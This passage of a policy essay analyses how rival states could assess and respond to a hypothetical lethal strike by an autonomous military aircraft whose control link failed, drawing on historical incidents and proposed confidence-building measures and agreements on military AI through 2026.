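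A missing log counts against A only if B expected to see one. In the strait, B has some reason to accept that the log is gone, because B's own forces shot the aircraft down over deep water. But B's analysts may not know whether A received a last message or recovered a recorder. If they thought there was an even chance that a log had survived, A's failure to produce one would raise the figure from 30% to about 41%.

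Even a log that was truly lost can raise suspicion, because a government planning a deniable attack might choose an aircraft that leaves no record. If deliberate attackers choose such aircraft more often than other states do, the missing log is weak evidence that the attack was planned. A's decision not to fit a recorder could then count against it, even if it made that decision years earlier to save money.

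Even a 67% chance that A ordered the strike would not mean that B should attack first. In the earlier example, striking first made sense only if the chance of a general attack by A was above 62%. If analysts thought that half of all deliberate strikes of this kind led to a general attack, a 67% chance that this strike was deliberate would imply only about a 34% chance of a general attack.

This arithmetic shows why two honest groups of analysts could disagree about the same missing log, though no cabinet is likely to do it. One group might initially suspect A less, or be readier to believe that no record could have survived.

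### What A could not promise

Like B's leaders, A's might not know whether an officer, an intruder or the software had caused the strike, though they would know whether they had ordered it themselves. If they blamed the software and later found evidence of an unauthorised order, B would have reason to doubt everything else they had said. It would be safer and more honest to say that they had not ordered the strike and did not yet know what had caused it, but this might sound evasive.

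Without knowing the cause, A could not promise that it had fixed the fault. This matters more for software than for a person. If a pilot fires by mistake, a commander can remove that pilot from duty, and other pilots may never make the same mistake. But A's other aircraft of the same type probably run the same software, so each might fire at the next ship that tracks it.

A could promise to require human approval for every shot, but B could not easily check whether A kept that promise. CNAS notes that outsiders can't readily verify whether an uncrewed system is under remote control, or what rules it would follow in an emergency. Outsiders can often observe where it flies, and may be able to see whether it carries weapons. B would therefore have more reason to believe a promise to keep the aircraft out of the strait than a promise to change its software.

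A might have to ground its whole fleet to be believed. If an accidental attacker would do this 70% of the time and a deliberate one 20% of the time (these numbers are invented too), grounding the fleet would lower the chance that the strike was deliberate from 30% to about 11%, even without a log. But if A had planned only a single attack, it could ground the fleet afterwards with little disruption to its plan, so grounding is better evidence that no further attack is coming than that nobody ordered the first.

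It would also deprive A of its patrols during a crisis, when A most wants to know what B's navy is doing. A's military might resist for that reason, and B might take the resistance as a sign of bad faith.

### The recorders that the Soviet Union hid

On 1 September 1983, a Soviet fighter shot down Korean Air Lines Flight 007 near the island of Sakhalin, killing all 269 people on board. The airliner was 360 miles off course when it was hit (Sayle, 1993, *Closing the File on Flight 007*). The Soviet government at first gave misleading accounts, but the US government played the fighter pilot's recorded radio calls at the United Nations. Within a week, Soviet officials admitted that their forces had shot the airliner down.

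That settled who was responsible, but not why the airliner was off course or whether Soviet commanders had known it was carrying passengers. Soviet officials said it was on a spying mission. The flight recorders could help test that claim. The Soviet military had recovered data from them in 1983, according to ICAO, the UN's civil aviation agency. The government kept this secret. Even Mikhail Gorbachev, who made openness a central policy, assured Western investigators that such records did not exist, the South China Morning Post reports.

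The records became public only after the Soviet Union collapsed. In October 1992, Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, released a transcript and secret reports, and said that all Soviet leaders of the past decade had known about them (Los Angeles Times, 1992). A month later, he gave South Korea what he called the black box, describing it as a "show of friendship and apology" (The Moscow Times). According to ICAO, South Korea had received the recorders' armoured containers and a copy of the voice tape. Russia handed over the original tapes in January 1993, and French accident investigators read them for ICAO. Russia also supplied a map of its radar tracking and a 1983 underwater video of the wreckage (ICAO, 1993).

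ICAO's investigators concluded that the airliner's crew had probably left the autopilot holding a constant heading without noticing. Soviet commanders had assumed the aircraft was a US spy plane and had not done everything they could to identify it. The records supported the conclusion that both sides had made mistakes, but by then nearly ten years had passed.

The case differs from the strait because the attacker held the victims' recorders, not its own. But it gives B good reason to doubt A if it says its records are lost, since one government said the same for years about records it had in storage. Yeltsin also found it easier to release them eventually because he could blame an earlier government. US President George H. W. Bush called the release courageous and said he was grateful, according to the White House (1992). A's leaders could expect less credit for disclosing their own mistake.

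The missing recorders didn't lead to war. The US government condemned the attack and imposed sanctions on the Soviet airline, but it did not use force, even though 61 Americans were among the dead, according to the Los Angeles Times. Both countries had thousands of nuclear weapons, so US leaders had strong reasons for restraint whatever the recorders contained.

### Two radar disputes that recordings did not settle

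A recording can fail to persuade, as in the dispute over whether a South Korean destroyer locked its radar on to a Japanese patrol aircraft in December 2018. Eight days after the encounter, Japan's government released video from the aircraft, in which the crew react to the radar. According to The Korea Times' *Korea releases video to counter Japan's radar claim* (2019), South Korea answered with its own video and said the ship had been trying to rescue a North Korean fishing boat. It also accused the aircraft of flying dangerously low.

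Each government wanted data that the other would not release. South Korea asked for the signal's frequency, but Japan said this was confidential (The Korea Times, 2019). Japan proposed comparing its recordings with details of the destroyer's radar and the record of when the crew had used it. South Korea refused, and its defence ministry called the request "extremely rude" (The Japan Times, 2019).

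Japan then published the radar signal as a sound, after processing it "for information security". Japan's Ministry of Defense said in *MOD's final statement regarding the incident of an ROK naval vessel* that specialists had analysed the signal's frequency, strength and waveform and matched it to the STIR-180, a fire-control radar carried by the destroyer but not by a nearby South Korean patrol and rescue vessel. The published sound could not prove this to outsiders. A steady tone can suggest that a radar is tracking a target, but converting the signal to sound removes its original radio frequency, one of the best clues to the type of radar.

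The recordings did resolve a smaller point. South Korea had said the destroyer's crew did not answer the aircraft's radio calls because reception was poor and they had heard only the words "Korea coast". But one of the calls was clearly audible in South Korea's own video. According to the Japanese ministry, South Korean officials then said their radio operators had misheard it. Neither government changed its position on the radar, and Japan ended the talks in January 2019.

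Both governments withheld data, and at least one of their accounts must have been wrong, so a refusal to share doesn't show which side is lying. In June 2024, the two countries agreed on measures to prevent another incident while still disagreeing about the first, the South China Morning Post reports. The measures include keeping a safe distance between warships and patrol aircraft, according to Asia Business Daily's *Resolution of Korea-Japan Patrol Aircraft Conflict*. Defence ties had been largely frozen since 2018. Both countries are US allies and worry about North Korea, so they had reasons to set the argument aside, but A and B may not have such reasons.

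Japan had a similar dispute with China in December 2025, and this time the two governments agreed on more of the facts. The Japanese Ministry of Defense's *Radar Illumination of JASDF Aircraft by Chinese Military Aircraft* (2025) says that J-15 fighters from the Chinese carrier Liaoning twice directed radar at Japanese F-15 fighters south-east of Okinawa on 6 December, first for about three minutes and then for about half an hour.

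A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the fighters had used their radar to search, which he called normal in flight training, according to Jiji Press' *China Claims Radar Lock-On Conducted for Search Purposes* (2025). Japan's defence ministry said the purpose was unclear but might have been fire control, because the signal was intermittent, according to Adnkronos' *Chinese Military Aircraft Locks Radar on ASDF Jets* (2025). A fighter's radar can do both, so the two sides disagreed about how the pilots had used it. Even a full recording of the signal might not have settled that. Japan's defence minister did not name the type of radar, and analysts suspected that he wanted to hide what Japan could detect, according to Naval News' *Japan Protests After Chinese J-15 Figthers Lock Radar on JASDF Jets* (2025).

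The two governments also argued about whether China had warned Japan of the training. A state-affiliated Chinese outlet published audio of a Chinese warship notifying a Japanese one, according to The Standard's *China rejects Japans radar lock claim releases audio of drill notification*. The next day, the Japan Ministry of Defense (2025) confirmed that a Japanese ship had received a short message about flight training, but said the message did not include the scale of the training or the airspace. China Daily's *Beijing: Japanese fighter jets harassed pre-notified exercise zone* (2025) reports that China's defence ministry maintained that its ship had given the time and place.

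The published audio established that China had sent a warning, but not whether the warning was adequate, and its release did little to improve relations. In June 2026, Chinese state television showed footage of further encounters with Japanese ships and aircraft (Wei, 2026, *China says it warned off multiple Japanese ‘provocations’ during carrier drills*). By November, China's navy was regularly operating near Japan (Defense News, 2026, *China has ‘normalized’ naval presence near Japan since political spat of 2025*). The wider political dispute between the two governments predated the radar incident, so better evidence about that incident was unlikely to end it.

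Nobody died in either radar dispute. In the strait, B's government would face more pressure to respond, and A's to defend its account. The governments in the radar disputes couldn't agree about a radar signal even though both sides' equipment and crews were intact, so A and B would probably have more difficulty agreeing.

### Two stray missiles

On 9 March 2022, an unarmed Indian cruise missile flew into Pakistan and crashed near the town of Mian Channu. It damaged property but hurt nobody. Pakistan's air force had tracked it, and its military described the flight publicly the next day. India's government waited until 11 March to admit that it had fired the missile by accident. It expressed regret and blamed a "technical malfunction" during routine maintenance.

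Pakistan wanted a joint investigation, but India did not agree to one. In August, India's air force said its own inquiry had found that officers had not followed procedures, and it dismissed three of them. The first explanation had therefore been incomplete at best. Pakistan's government had to decide how to respond months before India announced this result, and it never received the records needed to check the inquiry's findings.

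Even so, Pakistan did not retaliate. A single missile with no warhead made little sense as an attack, and no one had died, so Pakistan's leaders had evidence of an accident without having to rely on India's word. Press reports said that Pakistan had prepared to fire a missile in return but held back because something about the Indian launch looked wrong. If those reports are accurate, the crisis was more dangerous than its outcome suggests. The strike on the patrol ship would look much less like an accident, because that missile was armed and hit a military target.

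On 15 November 2022, during a large Russian missile attack on Ukraine, a missile hit a grain facility in the Polish village of Przewodów and killed two people. Early news reports, citing a US intelligence official, said that Russian missiles had crossed into Poland. Poland belongs to NATO, whose members have promised to treat an armed attack on one as an attack on all. The Polish government put some of its forces on higher alert.

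The wreckage alone could not easily show who had fired the missile, because it came from an S-300 air-defence system, which both Russia and Ukraine operate. But radars and other sensors had been watching the area. Within hours, US President Joe Biden said that the missile's trajectory made it unlikely to have come from Russia. The next day, NATO's secretary general said that it was probably a Ukrainian missile aimed at a Russian one, and that nothing suggested a deliberate attack on Poland. Ukraine's president at first rejected this account. In 2023, Polish investigators reached the same conclusion as NATO.

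Tracking the missile was enough to make an intentional attack implausible, without a log from the missile itself. The trajectory pointed to Ukraine, which depended on Polish help and was defending itself at the time. Tracking would be much less useful in the strait, because B already knows that A's aircraft fired, and A is a rival with a possible reason to attack.

Przewodów also shows the value of waiting, even briefly. If Polish leaders had retaliated based on the first reports, they would have targeted the wrong country. Within a day, they learned that those reports were wrong. B's leaders could also wait, but without a log or other records they might learn nothing more.

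Neither the stray missiles nor the earlier cases include an example of a log preventing retaliation. This doesn't show that logs are useless, because in most of these cases the injured government never saw the full records. A log would probably matter most when people have died, the two states are hostile, and the attack makes military sense, but none of these cases meets all three conditions.

### Why an innocent state might withhold its log

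Even if A had an honest explanation, it could refuse to release the log that would prove it, because the log would show B which of B's radars A can recognise and how good A's receivers are. The rule that permitted the launch would be especially sensitive, because B could use it to avoid triggering an attack or to trick another aircraft into firing at something else.

A's leaders might also want to hide the log because, even if it cleared them of ordering the attack, it could show that they had sent out an aircraft with a known fault. Families of the dead could use it to claim damages, and political opponents could demand resignations. Soviet officials had a similar incentive in 1983, because they had publicly claimed that the airliner was on a spying mission and its recorders could have undermined that claim.

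Colin Kahl, a former US defence official, warns in his response to Sisson that the transparency needed to build confidence or check compliance with an agreement may create security weaknesses, or fears of espionage, that keep states from cooperating at all.

A missing log is weaker evidence of a deliberate strike when A is secretive. Suppose A is so protective of its data that it would release a log after only 30% of accidents, instead of 80%. With the other inputs unchanged, a missing log would raise B's estimate of the chance that the strike was deliberate from 30% to about 37%, instead of 67%. However, a secretive state will also leave accidents unexplained more often.

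A could release part of the log, but B would wonder what A had left out. A could also let a neutral body examine the data, as Russia eventually did with the airliner's recorders, though A would have to trust that body to keep its secrets.

### Apology, compensation and restraint

A could apologise quickly, before it knew the cause. When an Iraqi jet hit the USS Stark in 1987, Iraq's president, Saddam Hussein, expressed regret within a day or so. Iraq said the pilot had made a mistake, but did not let US investigators question him. The US government accepted that the attack was an error without hearing from the best witness. But it also favoured Iraq over Iran, which gave it a reason to accept the apology, and B would not have that reason.

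An apology is weak evidence that the attack was a mistake, because a deliberate attacker could apologise too. Compensation costs money, but a state that thought the attack worth a military crisis would probably also be willing to pay. Both still acknowledge the harm, which may reduce the pressure to retaliate even if B remains unsure about the cause.

After US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, the US government apologised and said it had chosen the target using faulty information about the building's location. Chinese officials found this explanation unconvincing, but China still settled the claims, accepting $4.5 million for the victims and their families and later $28 million for the embassy.

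Punishing those responsible may also ease some of the anger. India could dismiss three officers because its inquiry had found what they did wrong. Without a log, A could not fairly decide whether to blame the officer who approved the rules for firing, the engineers who tested the classifier or the technicians who loaded the emitter library. It might punish nobody, which would offend B, or punish someone for appearance's sake, which would give its own personnel a reason to hide evidence next time.

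Visible restraint is stronger evidence than an apology because it can weaken A's position. A could pull its ships back from the strait, cancel an exercise or keep its crewed aircraft on the ground. If the strike were the start of a larger attack, these steps would give B time to prepare and waste the advantage of striking first. They would therefore address B's fear of another attack, but do less about its anger over the first.

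B could show similar restraint without accepting A's explanation, perhaps by keeping its air defences on alert but leaving its strike aircraft at their bases. Either side could quickly reverse such steps, so they would do little more than gain time. Compensation usually comes too late to affect the first decision about how to respond. The families of the Stark's dead waited almost two years for a settlement, and the families of those killed on the Iranian airliner waited nearly eight.

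## What could rival states agree in advance?

Rival states could agree on how their ships and aircraft should behave when they meet, how an aircraft should signal that it has lost contact with its operators, and what to tell each other after an accident. Diplomats call such arrangements confidence-building measures. Navies have relied on them since 1972, but most of the rules assume that every craft has a crew. As of December 2026, no agreement between rival powers appears to require either side to keep or share an autonomous weapon's diagnostic log.

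### The rules for encounters at sea

In the 1960s, US and Soviet warships often followed each other dangerously closely, and sometimes they collided. In May 1972 the two governments signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement. Ships had to keep clear of the other side's formations and could not simulate attacks by aiming guns or missile launchers at a passing ship. Each side also had to announce dangerous activities at sea, normally three to five days ahead. After a collision or other incident, the navies had to send each other information through their naval attachés, though the agreement did not specify any records to include.

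CNAS finds that the agreement reduced the number and severity of collisions and near-collisions but did not end them. Soviet warships still pushed US ships aside in the 1980s.

The Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, which more than 20 navies adopted in 2014, is voluntary. It lists actions that a prudent commander "might generally avoid" because others could misread them. One is simulating an attack by aiming guns, missiles or fire-control radars at a ship or aircraft. If B's crew aimed a fire-control radar at A's aircraft, they went against the code's advice, but the code would not have helped if they were using a search radar that the software mislabelled.

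This advice could prevent many mistaken attacks. In the earlier example, 20 fire-control radars tracked an aircraft and only 2 of the crews were about to shoot. Suppose 15 of the other 18 crews kept those radars off because of the code. An aircraft that attacked every fire-control radar tracking it would then make 3 mistaken attacks instead of 18. But lock-on would also become a more reliable warning, because 40% of the crews still tracking the aircraft (2 of 5) would be about to shoot, up from 10%. A's commanders might feel more justified in letting the aircraft fire first, even though most of its attacks would still be mistakes.

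The code also can't resolve factual disputes. Japan and South Korea had both adopted it before they argued over a destroyer's radar in 2018.

The US and Chinese defence ministries signed a memorandum on air and sea encounters in 2014 and added rules for meetings between aircraft in 2015. Neither document is a treaty. CNAS reports that Chinese warships have since come dangerously close to US ships several times.

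### Where uncrewed aircraft fit badly

Thomas Shugart (2024) writes in *Uncrewed but Confident* that the Russian pilots who brought down a US drone over the Black Sea in 2023 would have violated the Incidents at Sea Agreement if the drone had carried a crew. The agreement defines aircraft as "manned" craft. Shugart, a retired US submarine officer, also wrote the 2024 CNAS study.

The US–China memorandum of 2014 has similar gaps. It uses the law of the sea's definition of a warship, which requires a crew, so it appears to leave out uncrewed vessels. It discourages commanders from shining lights at a ship's bridge or lasers at people, but Shugart finds no guidance in it on blinding an uncrewed vessel's sensors or jamming its control link. If A and B had copied these rules, the jamming that isolated A's aircraft would not have broken them. Rival states could model a rule on a 1989 agreement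 in which the US and Soviet governments promised not to interfere with each other's command networks in ways that could injure people or damage equipment.

Radio procedures also depend on somebody listening. A crew can answer a voice call on a standard frequency, but A's aircraft may have no suitable radio, and without its link to shore, it could not pass the call to an officer there.

The 2014 memorandum does contain one rule that would matter after a crash. Under that rule, neither side should board or salvage the other's military vessels or aircraft without consent. But in December 2016, a Chinese navy crew took a US underwater drone from the sea off the Philippines and returned it five days later, so a rule like this may not hold for small objects with nobody aboard. B's navy would have a stronger motive to recover A's aircraft than the Chinese crew had to take the drone, because the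 aircraft had just killed B's sailors.

### An agreement on autonomous incidents

In their 2021 CNAS paper, Horowitz and Scharre proposed an International Autonomous Incidents Agreement, modelled on the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement. Negotiators would still have to decide most of its terms. Founders Pledge, a charity that helped pay for the 2024 study, lists the open questions in *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks*, including how an aircraft should show its level of autonomy, which areas should be off limits, and how states should share what they learn from accidents. The table gives one possible set of answers for A and B.

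| Subject | Possible rule | What the rival could check |
|---|---|---|
| Markings and signals | Armed uncrewed aircraft carry a distinctive light, broadcast their owner's identity, and send a special code if they lose contact | Whether the light and the broadcast are there, but not whether the code is true |
| Safe distance | Aircraft stay 60 km from the other side's warships, whose crews do not aim fire-control radars at aircraft beyond that distance | The distance, by radar; lock-on, by the aircraft's receiver |
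| Notification | Each side announces armed patrols, exercises and jamming a day ahead | Whether announced flights appear; small or stealthy aircraft could still fly unannounced |
| Responsibility | The owner answers for whatever its aircraft does, even if nobody ordered it | Ownership, from markings, radar tracks and debris |
| After an accident | The owner calls within 15 minutes, grounds aircraft of the same type and preserves all records | The call and the grounding, but not whether the records are complete |

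Civil aviation already has a signal for lost contact. In US airspace, an uncrewed aircraft whose control link fails can transmit the transponder code 7400 to tell air traffic controllers that nobody is steering it. Shugart proposes something similar for military craft that have "gone rogue". In the strait, B's captain would have known from such a code that the aircraft was acting alone and that switching off the radar might be wise. But B would also have learned that its jamming was working, so A's commanders might refuse to let the aircraft send the code during a crisis.

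A safe distance is easier to enforce. If the limit were 60 km, an aircraft flying at 250 metres a second would need 80 seconds to get from there to 40 km, the distance at which A's aircraft fired. B's crew would see the breach more than a minute before the aircraft got that close. But any limit based on distance could let one ship close a narrow strait to patrols, so the two sides would have to divide the area or take turns.

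The rule on responsibility would stop A from disowning the strike by blaming the software. The rule might also make it easier for A to admit early that the strike was its own, because the admission would no longer imply that A's leaders had ordered it.

Founders Pledge also mentions a "shoot second" promise, under which armed autonomous systems would not fire first but could fire back. Under this promise, A's aircraft would have had to wait for evidence of a missile launch. But B could not easily check the aircraft's rules for firing, so B would have to trust the promise until an incident tested it.

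### The CNAS exercise

The 2024 study came out of a workshop where former and serving US officials, military officers, scholars and AI company staff criticised a draft. According to Founders Pledge, one participant thought people had spent more hours that day on such measures for uncrewed systems than in all the time before. The remark may only be a guess, but it suggests that these proposals rest on little research.

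Jacquelyn Schneider ran a scenario exercise set in 2030. China was holding live-fire drills in the disputed Spratly Islands in the South China Sea, and the United States sent ships and aircraft to support the Philippines. Both sides had large numbers of autonomous systems in the area. The participants split into groups and worked out how the crisis might develop, depending on which measures the two governments had adopted beforehand.

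They concluded that the US and its allies should adopt safety rules for their own uncrewed craft even if China refused or cheated, Breaking Defense reports. Shugart told the outlet that the US would give up little by doing so, because it would probably program its craft to behave that way anyway. Accidents should be less likely if only one side's machines behave unpredictably than if both sides' do.

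Shugart writes that the exercises also suggest the measures may be ineffective in a full-blown crisis, when one or both sides may set them aside. Leaders may want to use uncrewed craft to pressure a rival, and to shoot at the rival's, because nobody dies. CNAS calls this a stabilising "half-rung" on the escalation ladder. A government that values this option has little reason to accept rules protecting uncrewed aircraft. But this reasoning holds only if nothing but machines is lost, and the aircraft in the strait killed people.

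The exercise sensibly compared groups with different measures, but it can't show how often real leaders would abandon an agreement. Many participants were American, and Chinese leaders may value such rules differently. CNAS describes Chinese officials as seeing trust as a condition for verification, whereas Western governments usually see verification as a way to build trust.

The study recommends starting with a declaration by the US and like-minded states, then making small additions to the US–China memoranda, and finally negotiating a fuller agreement. That agreement would include shared radio frequencies and a promise not to blind the other side's navigation sensors or control links. Either side could exempt its uncrewed systems at any time from every rule except a ban on carrying nuclear weapons. The exemption might persuade governments to sign, but it would also let A suspend the other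 rules when the strait became dangerous.

### The Brookings–Tsinghua proposals

Sisson wrote her model for a US–China dialogue that has brought together the Brookings Institution and Beijing's Tsinghua University since 2019. Her American and Chinese colleagues added their own proposals. Each proposal represents only its author's views, so Colin Kahl's ideas, for example, are not ones the Chinese side has agreed to.

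Kahl identifies a problem with all of them. Military and civilian networks may use the same AI software, and observers can hardly tell even which military drones contain AI. A rule for only "AI-enabled" aircraft would therefore invite arguments about which aircraft it covered.

His most relevant proposal avoids this. Both states would promise that a person must authorise any use of weapons in peacetime and routine encounters, such as intercepting an aircraft or shadowing a ship. Because the promise covers every weapon, B would not need to know whether a given aircraft contained AI. B would still not know whether A was keeping the promise, though in the strait it might find out afterwards. If B's own jamming had blocked the link when the missile was launched, nobody ashore could have approved that shot, so the launch would be evidence of a breach. A could reply that an officer had given approval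 before take-off, or that a crisis is not a "routine encounter", so the text would need to rule out both answers.

Kahl also suggests a shared list of failure types and common definitions of terms such as "accidental destruction of function". This would give A and B the same vocabulary after a strike. The two states would have little to verify because neither would be promising anything, but a government could choose whichever category suited it. It might also choose the wrong category in good faith, so the list would need a category for causes that nobody has yet established.

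A standard message for unintended effects would be more useful early on. Kahl does not specify the wording, but the message could state whose aircraft was involved, when contact failed, where the owner's other armed aircraft are, and when the next message will come. B could check some of this at once, since its radars would show whether A's other aircraft were turning back.

Sun Chenghao proposes logging errors by type and effect, and reporting regularly on cases where a system's decision differed greatly from what its operators expected, such as a drone misidentifying a target. He does not say that rivals should exchange these logs. If they did, each could check the other's log against its own records. Suppose state B's ships tracked state A's patrols 30 times in a month, but A's log listed only 22 encounters. Either A's receivers missed eight or A left them out, and B could ask which. A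 might refuse to answer, to avoid revealing what its receivers can detect.

Even a private log could prevent accidents. If the software had wrongly flagged the same type of patrol ship on ten earlier flights, A's engineers could have found the errors in the log and corrected the software before the eleventh.

### The first hour after the strike

A's commanders might not know that their aircraft had fired, because the link was down, but B's navy would know within seconds. B would therefore probably call first, and an agreement that only required the aircraft's owner to report an accident would leave the first report to the side that knew less.

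Political leaders need time to gather and be briefed, so the two naval headquarters should speak first. The agreement would have to name a post staffed day and night, a language, and a way to prove who is calling. Kahl proposes text and voice checks, since AI can now imitate an official's voice. The table illustrates how the hour might go.

| Minutes after the strike | Who speaks | What they can say without a log |
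|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | B's naval duty officer calls A's | When and where the missile hit, and where the aircraft came from |
| 10–20 | A's duty officer calls back | Whether the aircraft was A's, when its link failed, and where A's other armed aircraft are |
| 20–40 | The two defence ministers | Whether A's leaders ordered the strike, what A does not yet know, and which flights it is stopping |
| 40–60 | Both headquarters | How to keep rescuers safe, who may approach the wreckage, and when they will speak again |

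Setting a time for the next call may matter as much as anything said in the first one, because B's leaders are more likely to wait if they know when they will hear more.

The two sides could also exchange some evidence within the hour. A could send the control station's record of when contact failed. If B had been jamming the aircraft, B's records should show the same time, though B would have to admit to the jamming to confirm it. B could send the aircraft's track and state which radar its crew had been using. A could also seal the aircraft's pre-flight instructions with a hash, as in the glass box scheme. None of this would explain the classification, but it could show B that A's account agreed with facts B already knew.

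A communication channel helps only if people use it. In May 2025, the heads of military operations in India and Pakistan agreed on a ceasefire by telephone. The two countries already had a hotline in 2022, when an Indian missile strayed into Pakistan, but Pakistan's government complained that India had not told it promptly. In February 2023, after a US fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his US counterpart. According to CNAS, Chinese officials tend to see military contacts as a reward for better behaviour, whereas US officials value them most when relations are worst.

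### What governments had agreed by December 2026

The newest channel is between the United States and China, agreed by Presidents Trump and Xi in Washington in September 2026 and announced by the US government on 25 September. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, described it as a direct way for the two countries to alert each other to serious AI incidents. He also expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models.

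It is unclear whether the channel would carry a message about a misfired missile. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that the warnings would concern incidents involving each side's AI models, and that public statements do not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert. If officials set it up with runaway or stolen software in mind, a naval officer might not know how to reach it.

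After Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks contains this agreement. "SI", for superintelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.

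The two governments also described it differently. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Bessent as saying that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions". China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported only that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. Even under Bessent's wording, someone would have to decide whether one missile fired at one patrol ship is a "major" action. Kitsch Liao, an analyst at the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, told VOA that there are still too few concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start a war. Officials could use such scenarios to work out what a word like "major" covers before a crisis.

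Wider talks also ended without binding rules. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty, restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its parties met in Geneva in November to decide whether to negotiate on autonomous weapons. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate". The parties instead gave a group of government experts two years to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (Anews, 2026) reports that the experts may recommend a binding protocol. A month before the Geneva meeting, 163 states had backed a call in a UN General Assembly committee to negotiate one.

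Because the convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, a single state can block a text. RBC-Ukraine's *Росія не зняла заперечень*, which relays the Guardian's reporting, also reports that in September US and Russian delegates removed from the draft a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike. That requirement is close to what Bessent said Trump and Xi had accepted two months later. The US government may distinguish between a general principle and a legal duty to check each target, and that difference would determine whether A's aircraft could fire.

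The US government launched its Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy in The Hague in February 2023. Breaking Defense reports that representatives of more than 50 countries met near Washington in March 2024 to discuss how to put it into practice. The declaration is not legally binding, and China and Russia had not endorsed it by the end of 2024. At the February 2026 summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a list of principles, but the United States and China did not.

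The Political Declaration comes closest to a rule about records. It calls on states to document their military AI in a way that their own defence personnel can audit, which might help A's investigators but gives B no right to see anything. The A Coruña principles encourage states to share information about how they oversee such systems, where national security allows. International civil aviation rules require an inquiry after a serious accident and treat the flight recorders as central evidence, but they don't apply to military aircraft. The Geneva experts could still add a duty to keep logs to their instrument, since its content remains open.

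### A ban, limits on use, or voluntary rules?

Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people or that humans can't meaningfully control, and to restrict the rest (Anews, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) also wants to ban weapons whose effects are unpredictable. It contrasts them with a bullet, whose path the shooter can foresee (Los Angeles Times, *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). With a clear ban, commanders wouldn't each have to decide during a crisis how much autonomy is safe.

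A treaty might not have covered A's aircraft. The aircraft attacked a radar, so a ban on weapons that target people would not apply, even though sailors died. A ban on weapons without meaningful human control would apply only if the treaty required that control at the moment of firing, not just when commanders set the rules before take-off.

The main difficulty with a ban is cheating, since a software update could turn a remotely piloted aircraft into an autonomous weapon once inspectors had left. CNAS concludes that the spread of such weapons at sea and in the air is probably inevitable, and that rivals should focus on rules of behaviour. Supporters of a ban can answer that a treaty may change what governments consider acceptable even without inspections. The 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, which has no inspections, made those weapons disreputable, but the Soviet Union secretly kept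 a large programme for years.

States could keep their weapons but agree to limit where, when and against what they fire them. This would suit the strait better than a ban on particular designs, because the same aircraft might be acceptable in a declared war and too dangerous on a peacetime patrol. But a rule that allowed attacks only on military equipment would have permitted this one, since a warship's radar is military equipment. Requiring a person to approve every shot outside war would have saved the sailors. However, a state that obeyed this rule would risk losing its patrols to any rival with a jammer, and it could not tell whether the rival's aircraft were obeying the rule too.

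Governments could adopt voluntary measures fastest, because these need no treaty and can build on rules that navies already know. Opponents see them as a way to put off binding law. After the Geneva conference, Nicole van Rooijen, who heads Stop Killer Robots, said that delaying a treaty "puts civilians and humanity at risk". States can adopt voluntary measures and still negotiate a treaty, but a government that prefers no treaty can cite its voluntary promises as a reason to wait.

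A harder objection is that states are more likely to break voluntary rules in a crisis, when they need them most. India and China had several agreements to keep their border calm, but in 2020 their soldiers still fought and killed each other. CNAS suggests that the agreements may still have saved lives, because the troops fought with fists and clubs instead of firearms. A and B could make their own rules harder to abandon by requiring, say, 48 hours' notice before either side suspends them. A government could ignore that requirement too, but if it gave notice, the other side's captains would know to keep their fire-control radars off and their ships at a distance.
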